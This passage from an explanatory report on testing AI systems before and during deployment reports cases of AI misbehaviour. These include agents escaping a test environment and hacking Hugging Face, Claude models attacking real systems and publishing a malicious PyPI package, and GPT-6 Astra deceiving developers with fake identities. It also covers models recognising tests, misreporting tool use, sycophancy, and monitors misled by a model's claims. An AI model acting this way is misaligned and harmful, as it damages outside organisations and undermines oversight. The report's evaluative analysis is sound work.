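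A force can carry out such a check without the training data by sending volunteers of known ethnicity past the cameras and comparing the errors, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the same company's software in 2022. This also measures what matters to passers-by, because balanced training data do not guarantee equal error rates. Under the principles the Court of Appeal set out, the duty continues over time and a force must exercise it "in substance, with rigour". Because the laboratory found clear ethnic differences only at lower thresholds, a force that lowers its threshold would have good reason to check again.

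*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected by its algorithm should have to test it. The court's choice of the government seems right on practical grounds, because Bridges could not make NEC cooperate, whereas a police force can refuse to buy software that it isn't allowed to test.

The equality duty, however, applies only to public functions, so a supermarket using the same cameras to catch shoplifters would not owe it. Nor does the duty require anyone to show that the cameras are useful. *Government consultation on a new legal framework*, a submission to the Home Office's consultation by Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, proposes that Parliament go further. It would require police, and private organisations doing similar work, to get permission from an independent regulator for high-risk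 uses and to use only technology already certified against scientific standards. They propose this partly because their interviews with officers revealed a "worrying susceptibility" to suppliers who repackage basic tools, such as language models, as bespoke products without explaining how they work.

Certification would protect police forces that lack the skills to test software themselves, but they would still need local trials. Corsight's software did far worse on the street in Chelmsford than in the National Physical Laboratory's test, so a certificate based on the laboratory result would have misled Essex Police.

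### What happens when the maker pays

Medical researchers have measured how often studies favour a product when its maker pays for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies had results favouring the product 1.27 times as often (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 of the other studies had favourable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

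Some of the gap could arise without bias, because companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising products. But in sponsored studies, the conclusions also matched the study's own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies, and the quality of the drug cannot explain that. The estimate comes from only six papers, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that the conclusions of some sponsored studies went further than their data.

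Standard quality checks did not reveal the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at randomising patients, following them up and reporting all the outcomes, and they were better at blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues say that a sponsor can still influence a study through the framing of the question and the "spin" in the conclusions, among other ways. A sponsor can run a flawless trial and still get the answer it wants by comparing a new drug with a weak rival. A port that sets a target for false alerts but none for useful interventions does something similar, whether or not it means to.

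Two more recent or narrower studies help to show the size of the effect.

| Studies | Funding | Favourable to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited clinical trials, 2019 to 2022 | Industry only | 279 of 303 (92%) |
| Most cited clinical trials, 2019 to 2022 | Industry and others | 85 of 106 (80%) |
| Trials of additives in infant formula | Industry | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Trials of additives in infant formula | Not industry | 7 of 11 (64%) |
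| Trials of additives in infant formula | Not declared or unclear | 10 of 16 (63%) |

The first two rows come from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Both groups of trials had some industry funding, so the comparison shows only what difference it made when a company was the sole funder.

The infant formula figures come from *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But industry trials reached a positive conclusion 1.26 times as often as independent ones, which is well within Cochrane's range. The study included only 11 independent trials, so it had little chance of detecting an effect of that size. Detecting a difference between 64% and 80% four times out of five would have required about 120 trials in each group.

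An effect of this size is a reason to trust a sponsor's favourable conclusion somewhat less, but not to ignore it. The effect may well be larger for AI pilots, because drug companies usually have to register their trials and satisfy a regulator, while the city of Nice could design a test, run it and announce the result by itself.

### What insiders do better

Insiders have advantages that outsiders can't fully match. Only the police can add volunteers to a live watchlist without warning the officers who judge the alerts, or look up how long each arrested person had been wanted. Companies that sponsor trials also tend to have the money and staff to run them well, which may be why their trials were better blinded.

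Even in the Berlin trial, which had the best design of the four that Yeung and Li compare, the German federal police ran the trial with the rail operator and then evaluated it themselves. They concluded that the software had potential, but that they first had to settle who would be responsible for what and which databases it would search. Comparing three suppliers probably helped, because no single company's sale depended on the whole trial.

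An interested party can also make its work easier to trust by publishing data that others can reanalyze. Waymo has an interest in showing that its taxis are safe, but researchers at an insurers' institute made their own comparison from crash reports and also found far fewer crashes than among human drivers. Outsiders can be biased too. Big Brother Watch does not depend on the police for money, but it campaigns against facial recognition, and its headline figure for false alerts was a poor guide to the software in use by then.

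In most pilots, the organisation that may adopt the system should run the trial, because it has the staff, the records and the legal duties. An outside evaluator should agree the question and the pass mark with the organisation beforehand. The evaluator should also see the raw data and be free to publish without permission. The supplier should provide the software and details of any changes to it, but have no part in judging the result.

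### Access on a company's terms

That division is hard to achieve for frontier AI, the most capable models that companies are building. The developer is often a model's first user and holds nearly all the evidence about it before release. Outsiders can see an unreleased model only if the company lets them, and the company can set conditions.

METR, the research group behind the experiment with programmers, has worked under several such arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR could therefore state its own conclusions, though readers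 might not see all the evidence behind them.

Confidentiality also limits how much an evaluator's staff can check each other's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules make companies more willing to share information, but they also leave few colleagues able to catch a mistake.

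The UK AI Security Institute differs because the British government funds it. It builds its own tests and publishes results, including ones that make a model look dangerous. In December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Because the institute is publicly funded, it has no commercial reason to please developers, but it still needs access to models that private companies own.

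The investigation of a real incident shows how much depends on who frames the question. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI released its own 37-page report.

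The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack (Redwood Research, 2026). It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

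The narrow scope probably helped the investigators study the agents' conduct in depth in a few days, but it left out most of the company's conduct. The investigators were open about this limit. OpenAI could redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues stated at the front that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Other evaluators could include a similar statement, because it tells readers whether the redactions matter even when they cannot see what was removed.

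One commenter on the report's LessWrong page blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and thought legislators should consider compelling companies to allow it after serious incidents. The argument is strong for incidents that harm another company, as this one did, because a developer that may have made mistakes should not decide whether anyone examines them.

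### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need people inside the company who will talk to them. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

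OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

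The three gave a different account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to the press.

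The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to enforce its confidentiality rules, and it may be unable to discuss individual employees. But OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three did, so outsiders cannot check its account.

The case matters for evaluation even if OpenAI's account is correct. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Other employees may also become more cautious about what they tell outsiders, especially if they don't know which rule their colleagues broke. Companies and evaluators could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an investigation begins, on what internal contacts may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Employees could then defend themselves by showing that they followed the rules, and the company could identify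 any rule that was broken.

### Embedded assessors and compulsory audits

Five weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements for staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to work inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, cover how the parties set the scope, resolve disputes, talk to employees, disclose conflicts of interest and publish findings. They also include cooling-off periods. These rules address several questions that the summer's investigation and the dismissals had raised.

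Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers intended. Transluce staff will judge the scope and quality of those tests and report to the company and the public. Judging the tests is more useful than checking whether a model passed them, because a model can easily pass a poor test.

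Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Many AI safety researchers say the new programme falls far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on AI policy, but he considers the four organisations credible and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

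Since the programme is a pilot, its owner could declare it a success on almost any grounds. OpenAI and the assessors could prevent that by stating now how they will judge whether the access was sufficient. For example, they could count how often assessors received the documents or records they requested within a few days, and how often the company refused. If they published those counts at the end, readers could judge the arrangement without relying on either side's impression.

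Illinois will go beyond voluntary agreements, which let a developer avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite anyone. In July 2026, it became the first American state to adopt a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

How much the audits reveal will depend on the same details as in London and Nice. If auditors check a developer only against a safety plan that the company wrote, the company will have set its own standard. If they see only the records that the company selects, they will be in the same position as Fussey and Murray but may not get the same cooperation. And if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies generally do for financial audits, an auditor who reports a serious problem may lose a client. The state could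 avoid that conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

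## What do these lessons mean for testing an advanced AI model before release?

An auditor assigned to an AI developer would have to make many of the choices that police evaluators made, such as where to set a threshold and what to count as an error. But unlike a system in a police pilot, the model has no users yet, so testers have to guess how people will use it. A high score can also be bad news, because testers often want to know whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network.

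### Setting a cut-off for refusals

Developers often run a safety classifier alongside a model. The classifier is a program that scores each request for signs of harm and blocks those above a cut-off. This cut-off works much like the match threshold of a facial recognition system. Lowering it blocks more harmful requests and also more harmless ones.

The base rate matters here as much as it did on the street. Suppose the public sends a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a group of suspicious accounts sends 10,000, of which 100 are harmful. A lenient cut-off blocks 90% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. A strict cut-off blocks 99% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones.

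| Who is asking | Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | lenient | 90 | 5,000 |
| General public | strict | 99 | 30,000 |
| Suspicious accounts | lenient | 90 | 50 |
| Suspicious accounts | strict | 99 | 300 |

For the public, the strict setting blocks nine more harmful requests but also 25,000 more harmless ones. For the suspicious accounts, it blocks only about 250 more harmless requests. It therefore makes sense to use different settings for different users. OpenAI does something similar with its Astra model, which refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

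Errors are harder to confirm when testing an AI model than when testing cameras. An identity check can usually establish whether a camera alert was right, but a security engineer and a criminal may send a model the same request. Testers have to judge whether each request is harmful, so the measured error rates depend partly on who did the labelling, as they did when Cardiff's evaluators relied on the operators' opinions.

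### A pass mark that the developer wrote

Developers also set thresholds for the model as a whole. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are. It rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

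The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong the defences must be. A developer could make it more precise by listing the targets before testing.

OpenAI did apply its rule cautiously. While Astra was still in development, the company said it could not "rule out" the Critical level and began to prepare on that basis. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a developer has to take precautions unless it can rule out a danger, a small or badly designed test leads to more precautions. In the National Physical Laboratory's equity test, by contrast, a small study makes a pass more likely.

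But the developer still decides when a doubt is serious enough to act on and what to do about it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the company added tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. The rating therefore affected how the model was released but didn't prevent its release.

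### One attempt and fifty attempts

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the failure rate per attempt understates the risk from someone who keeps trying.

The formula for a false match against a watchlist also applies here. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is:

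1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On OpenAI's figures, *p* is 0.085 for Astra and 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of at least one success, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99% |

An attacker needs about six times as many attempts against Astra for the same chance of success. That helps, but someone with a script can easily make 50 attempts.

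The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. It holds if the attacker picks a new jailbreak at random each time from a pool like OpenAI's. If the attacker repeats the same jailbreak, the formula overstates the risk, because some jailbreaks hardly ever work however often someone sends them. The 2022 recruits' repeated walks were not independent either. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

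Repeated attempts on a model help the attacker, unlike repeated walks past a camera, which help the police. A developer can limit *k*, for example by suspending an account after several suspicious requests. This requires safeguards that analyze more than one conversation at a time, and OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to do this.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Once a model is public, millions of people send it requests, and a failure that never appeared in testing may happen every day. By the rule of three, a model that passes 1,000 tests without failing could still fail up to about 0.3% of the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the same number of tests by measuring how close the model came to failing each one.

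A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refused once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the request many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities. Essex Police got a rough equivalent by replaying their video at a lower threshold.

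Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They take the ten highest probabilities from the test, convert each probability *p* to −log(−log *p*), plot the results against the logarithm of how rare such a request is, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to forecast the probabilities for requests rarer than any in the test.

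An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that testers try 1,000 requests and measure the first two rows of this table.

| How rare the request is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | forecast |

The chances in the first two rows are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. On the straight line, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in rarity, so the next two exponents are −1.5 and −0.75. If the testers had sent each of their 1,000 requests once, they would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers, but 100,000 requests of the same kind would more likely than not produce at least one.

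The researchers tested the method on Claude models by trying to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Of all their forecasts of the single most dangerous request, 72% were that close.

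A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean the true figure is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Some of the other forecasts must have been much further off, because the average error for the most dangerous request was about fiftyfold. But the simpler method that the researchers used for comparison, which fits a curve to all the requests instead of the extremes, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more serious mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

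Jones and colleagues tested deployments only up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. They also assumed the test requests were the same kind as the real ones. If attackers invent a new kind of jailbreak after release, the forecast no longer applies.

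### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test requests more realistic by taking them from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Testers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for misbehaviour, such as banned content or lies about using a tool.

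The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least half between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. The usual tests did so in 7, little better than chance.

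OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That error is far smaller than the tenfold margin for rare failures, but the forecasts were for kinds of misbehaviour common enough to count.

A much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did about as well overall and was more accurate for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was mainly useful where behaviour changed a lot, which is also where a developer most needs a warning.

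Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but claims to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, and estimate that an identical set-up would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. The gap between the laboratory's results and Chelmsford's may have had a similar cause.

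OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that could still happen almost 5,000 times daily. Old conversations can't show what people will try when a model gains new abilities, either. A developer can only learn that by releasing the model in stages.

Only developers have these conversations, so outside evaluators need a substitute. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecasting error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI found that these forecasts were weakest for technical work and for agents. Those uses have changed most since the WildChat conversations took place, so an auditor relying on old public data would know least about them.

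### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a camera, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The nearest equivalent in the police trials was people seeing the signs and turning back.

According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker's team first saw unprompted signs of test awareness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mentioned in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. Test recognition has since become much more common. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Across six groups of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations.

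That measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which isn't the same as noticing one while it works. So the researchers also searched the model's chains of thought for remarks about being tested. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

Safety tests may measure how a model behaves when it believes someone is checking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether models act as their developers intend. A police force would have the same problem if its officers judged alerts more carefully whenever an evaluator was in the control room.

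Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same as the share for real conversations. For agents that use tools, OpenAI has to simulate the files and websites the agent would work with, which is harder to do realistically. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It was wrong in 11.6% of cases when the simulation was basic. After the researchers supplied more context, such as a copy of the original code, it was wrong in 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

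But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. To see what it would do, testers usually have to invent a scenario, and invented scenarios are the kind that models recognise as tests. A developer therefore needs to test with both ordinary conversations and invented scenarios, and should give less weight to good behaviour in the invented ones.

### Twenty-three break-ins on one network

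Whether a model recognises a test matters less when testers want to know what it can do, because a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown the ability whether or not it believed the network was real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for ability when OpenAI's models broke into its simulated company network, Zero Energy. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier networks. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

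Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. It succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 78%.

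The result is strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-defended network. It is much weaker evidence about how many real networks they could break into, because all 23 runs attacked the same one. If Zero Energy were a random choice from all networks with similar defences, breaking into it would be consistent with being able to break into only 5% of them. Even that rate could be dangerous, because an attacker who tried 20 such networks would have a 64% chance of getting into at least one, provided nobody noticed and intervened.

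The test conditions also differed from a real attack, and not all in the same direction.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the model's success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | higher than for the public version |
| No security team watching or responding | higher than against an actively defended network |
| Extra internal access at the start, by mistake | higher than for an attacker starting outside |
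| Smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users | could be either |
| No internet access | probably lower |

Thesis9 explains that the setup error started the models roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, although they had no login details. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often they could get that foothold. It also can't show whether they would avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

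Testing with the safeguards switched off was reasonable, because it shows what someone could do after getting round them. The result does not measure the risk from the public version, nor is the 91.5% refusal rate a measure of what the model can do. A full estimate of the risk would need both figures and the chance that a defender stops the attack.

AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a longer test or better prompting might have revealed more ability. That is right for this network, but the network had no defenders, which tends to make the result overstate what the model could do against real, defended networks.

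More varied targets would help show how widely the ability applies. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's test, which used 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The model that had solved every completed run on Zero Energy failed most of these challenges. The tasks differ, so the two results are compatible, but they give very different impressions of the model when read separately.

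### Tests that reached the real internet

A test can also become an unplanned deployment. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had named Irregular, which later tested Astra, as the outside partner whose test environment was involved in the first three incidents.

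In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. Investigators gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the surrounding task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the investigators edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic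 concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuing the task.

A model's belief that it is in a test can distort the results, because the model may behave better if it thinks someone is checking or worse if it thinks nothing is real.

The incident rate here also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which the model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six of them, or about one run in 23,500. But most runs presumably gave the model no reason to attack anything outside the exercise. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

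The 30% figure is hard to interpret, as Anthropic acknowledges. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. The result therefore doesn't show how often they would do the same on a real network.

Anthropic had not found signs of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Mansfield's five sunny days left a similar gap because they did not cover other weather.

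AISI had its own incident on 28 July. In ten of its 122 tests with seven models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of the ten runs involved Mythos 5 and the others GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in Anthropic's cases, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Better isolation would therefore have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but AISI's test also needed firm limits on what the agents could do online.

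For its next test of this behaviour, AISI used another AI model to simulate the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, and attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

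OpenAI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be correct, because OpenAI used its own alignment evaluations, while AISI recreated the circumstances of the earlier incidents with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI's result is more informative for organisations that want to use Astra for ordinary coding, and AISI's for those that plan to use it for security testing.

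Testers who connect a capable agent to the internet should plan the work as a pilot deployment. The instructions should specify which systems the agent may access. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did this. The testers should also check the isolation before each run and have a way to stop it quickly, because the runs in those incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The owners of the systems that Claude attacked had even less choice about being involved than the people who walked past the police cameras in London, because nobody had told them about the test.

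The stopping mechanism should not rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that could block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated would have misled them too.

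## What can staged release and monitoring show after a model is released?

Tests before release miss some faults that appear only when real people use the model. A developer can limit the damage from these faults by releasing the model in stages. For example, a random 1% of users might get the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the share then rises in steps to 100%. Such a release is a pilot deployment if the developer is willing to go back to the old version at each step.

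### A trial with its own comparison group

Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. On a service with 500 million weekly users, a full release would harm about 5,000 people in its first week, while a release to 1% of users would harm about 50.

A small first stage also provides a comparison group, which the London police trials lacked. This takes little extra effort, but the old and new versions have to run at the same time. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models and found that the rates often changed more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Some of the changes may have come from the company's own adjustments, such as edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer that compares this month's model with last month's could therefore credit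 or blame the new model for changes that had another cause.

The first stage also has to be large enough to detect an increase in failures. The table gives the number of replies each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a failure has become twice as common. The last column assumes that 5 million people have the new version and each gets 20 replies a week.

| Failure rate of the old version | Replies needed in each group | Time to collect them |
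|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | under half an hour |
| 1 in 1 million | 23.5 million | under two days |
| 1 in 10 million | 235 million | over two weeks |

These times are underestimates, because the calculation assumes that the developer recognises every failure and that all replies are independent, which replies to the same user are not. The first half hour would also include only people awake at that time, so a stage should probably last at least a week.

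Before the first user gets the new version, the developer should write a stopping rule that specifies which failures to count, how much worse than the old version is too much, and who can halt the release. Staff will want to check the results every day, and each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. Ten checks on accumulating data, each at the usual 5% level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. That is acceptable for a safety rule, since a false alarm only delays the release, but repeated checks like these would be a poor basis for claiming that the new version is better.

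A stage of one or two weeks cannot reveal harms that take months to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. It also provides little evidence about determined attackers, who may not be among the first 1% of users.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on a small group of users and still released a bad version to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and then check the result in several ways.

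| Check | What it covers | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on stored test sets | Generally good |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | No test for sycophancy |
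| Small A/B test, which gives some users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease and began the release on Thursday 24 April, finishing it the next day. Staff then watched early use for two days. By Sunday they saw that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

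The company's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One change affected reinforcement learning, in which a model's replies are scored and it becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those scores, and people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

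OpenAI therefore trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it largely by the same measure, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in training and testing. Approval was also an unreliable measure in two other evaluations. The Cardiff evaluators counted an alert as correct because an officer had accepted it, and METR's programmers approved of tools that were slowing them down.

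The update also changed several things at once, which had been a difficulty for South Wales Police too. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that did not show how the changes would work together.

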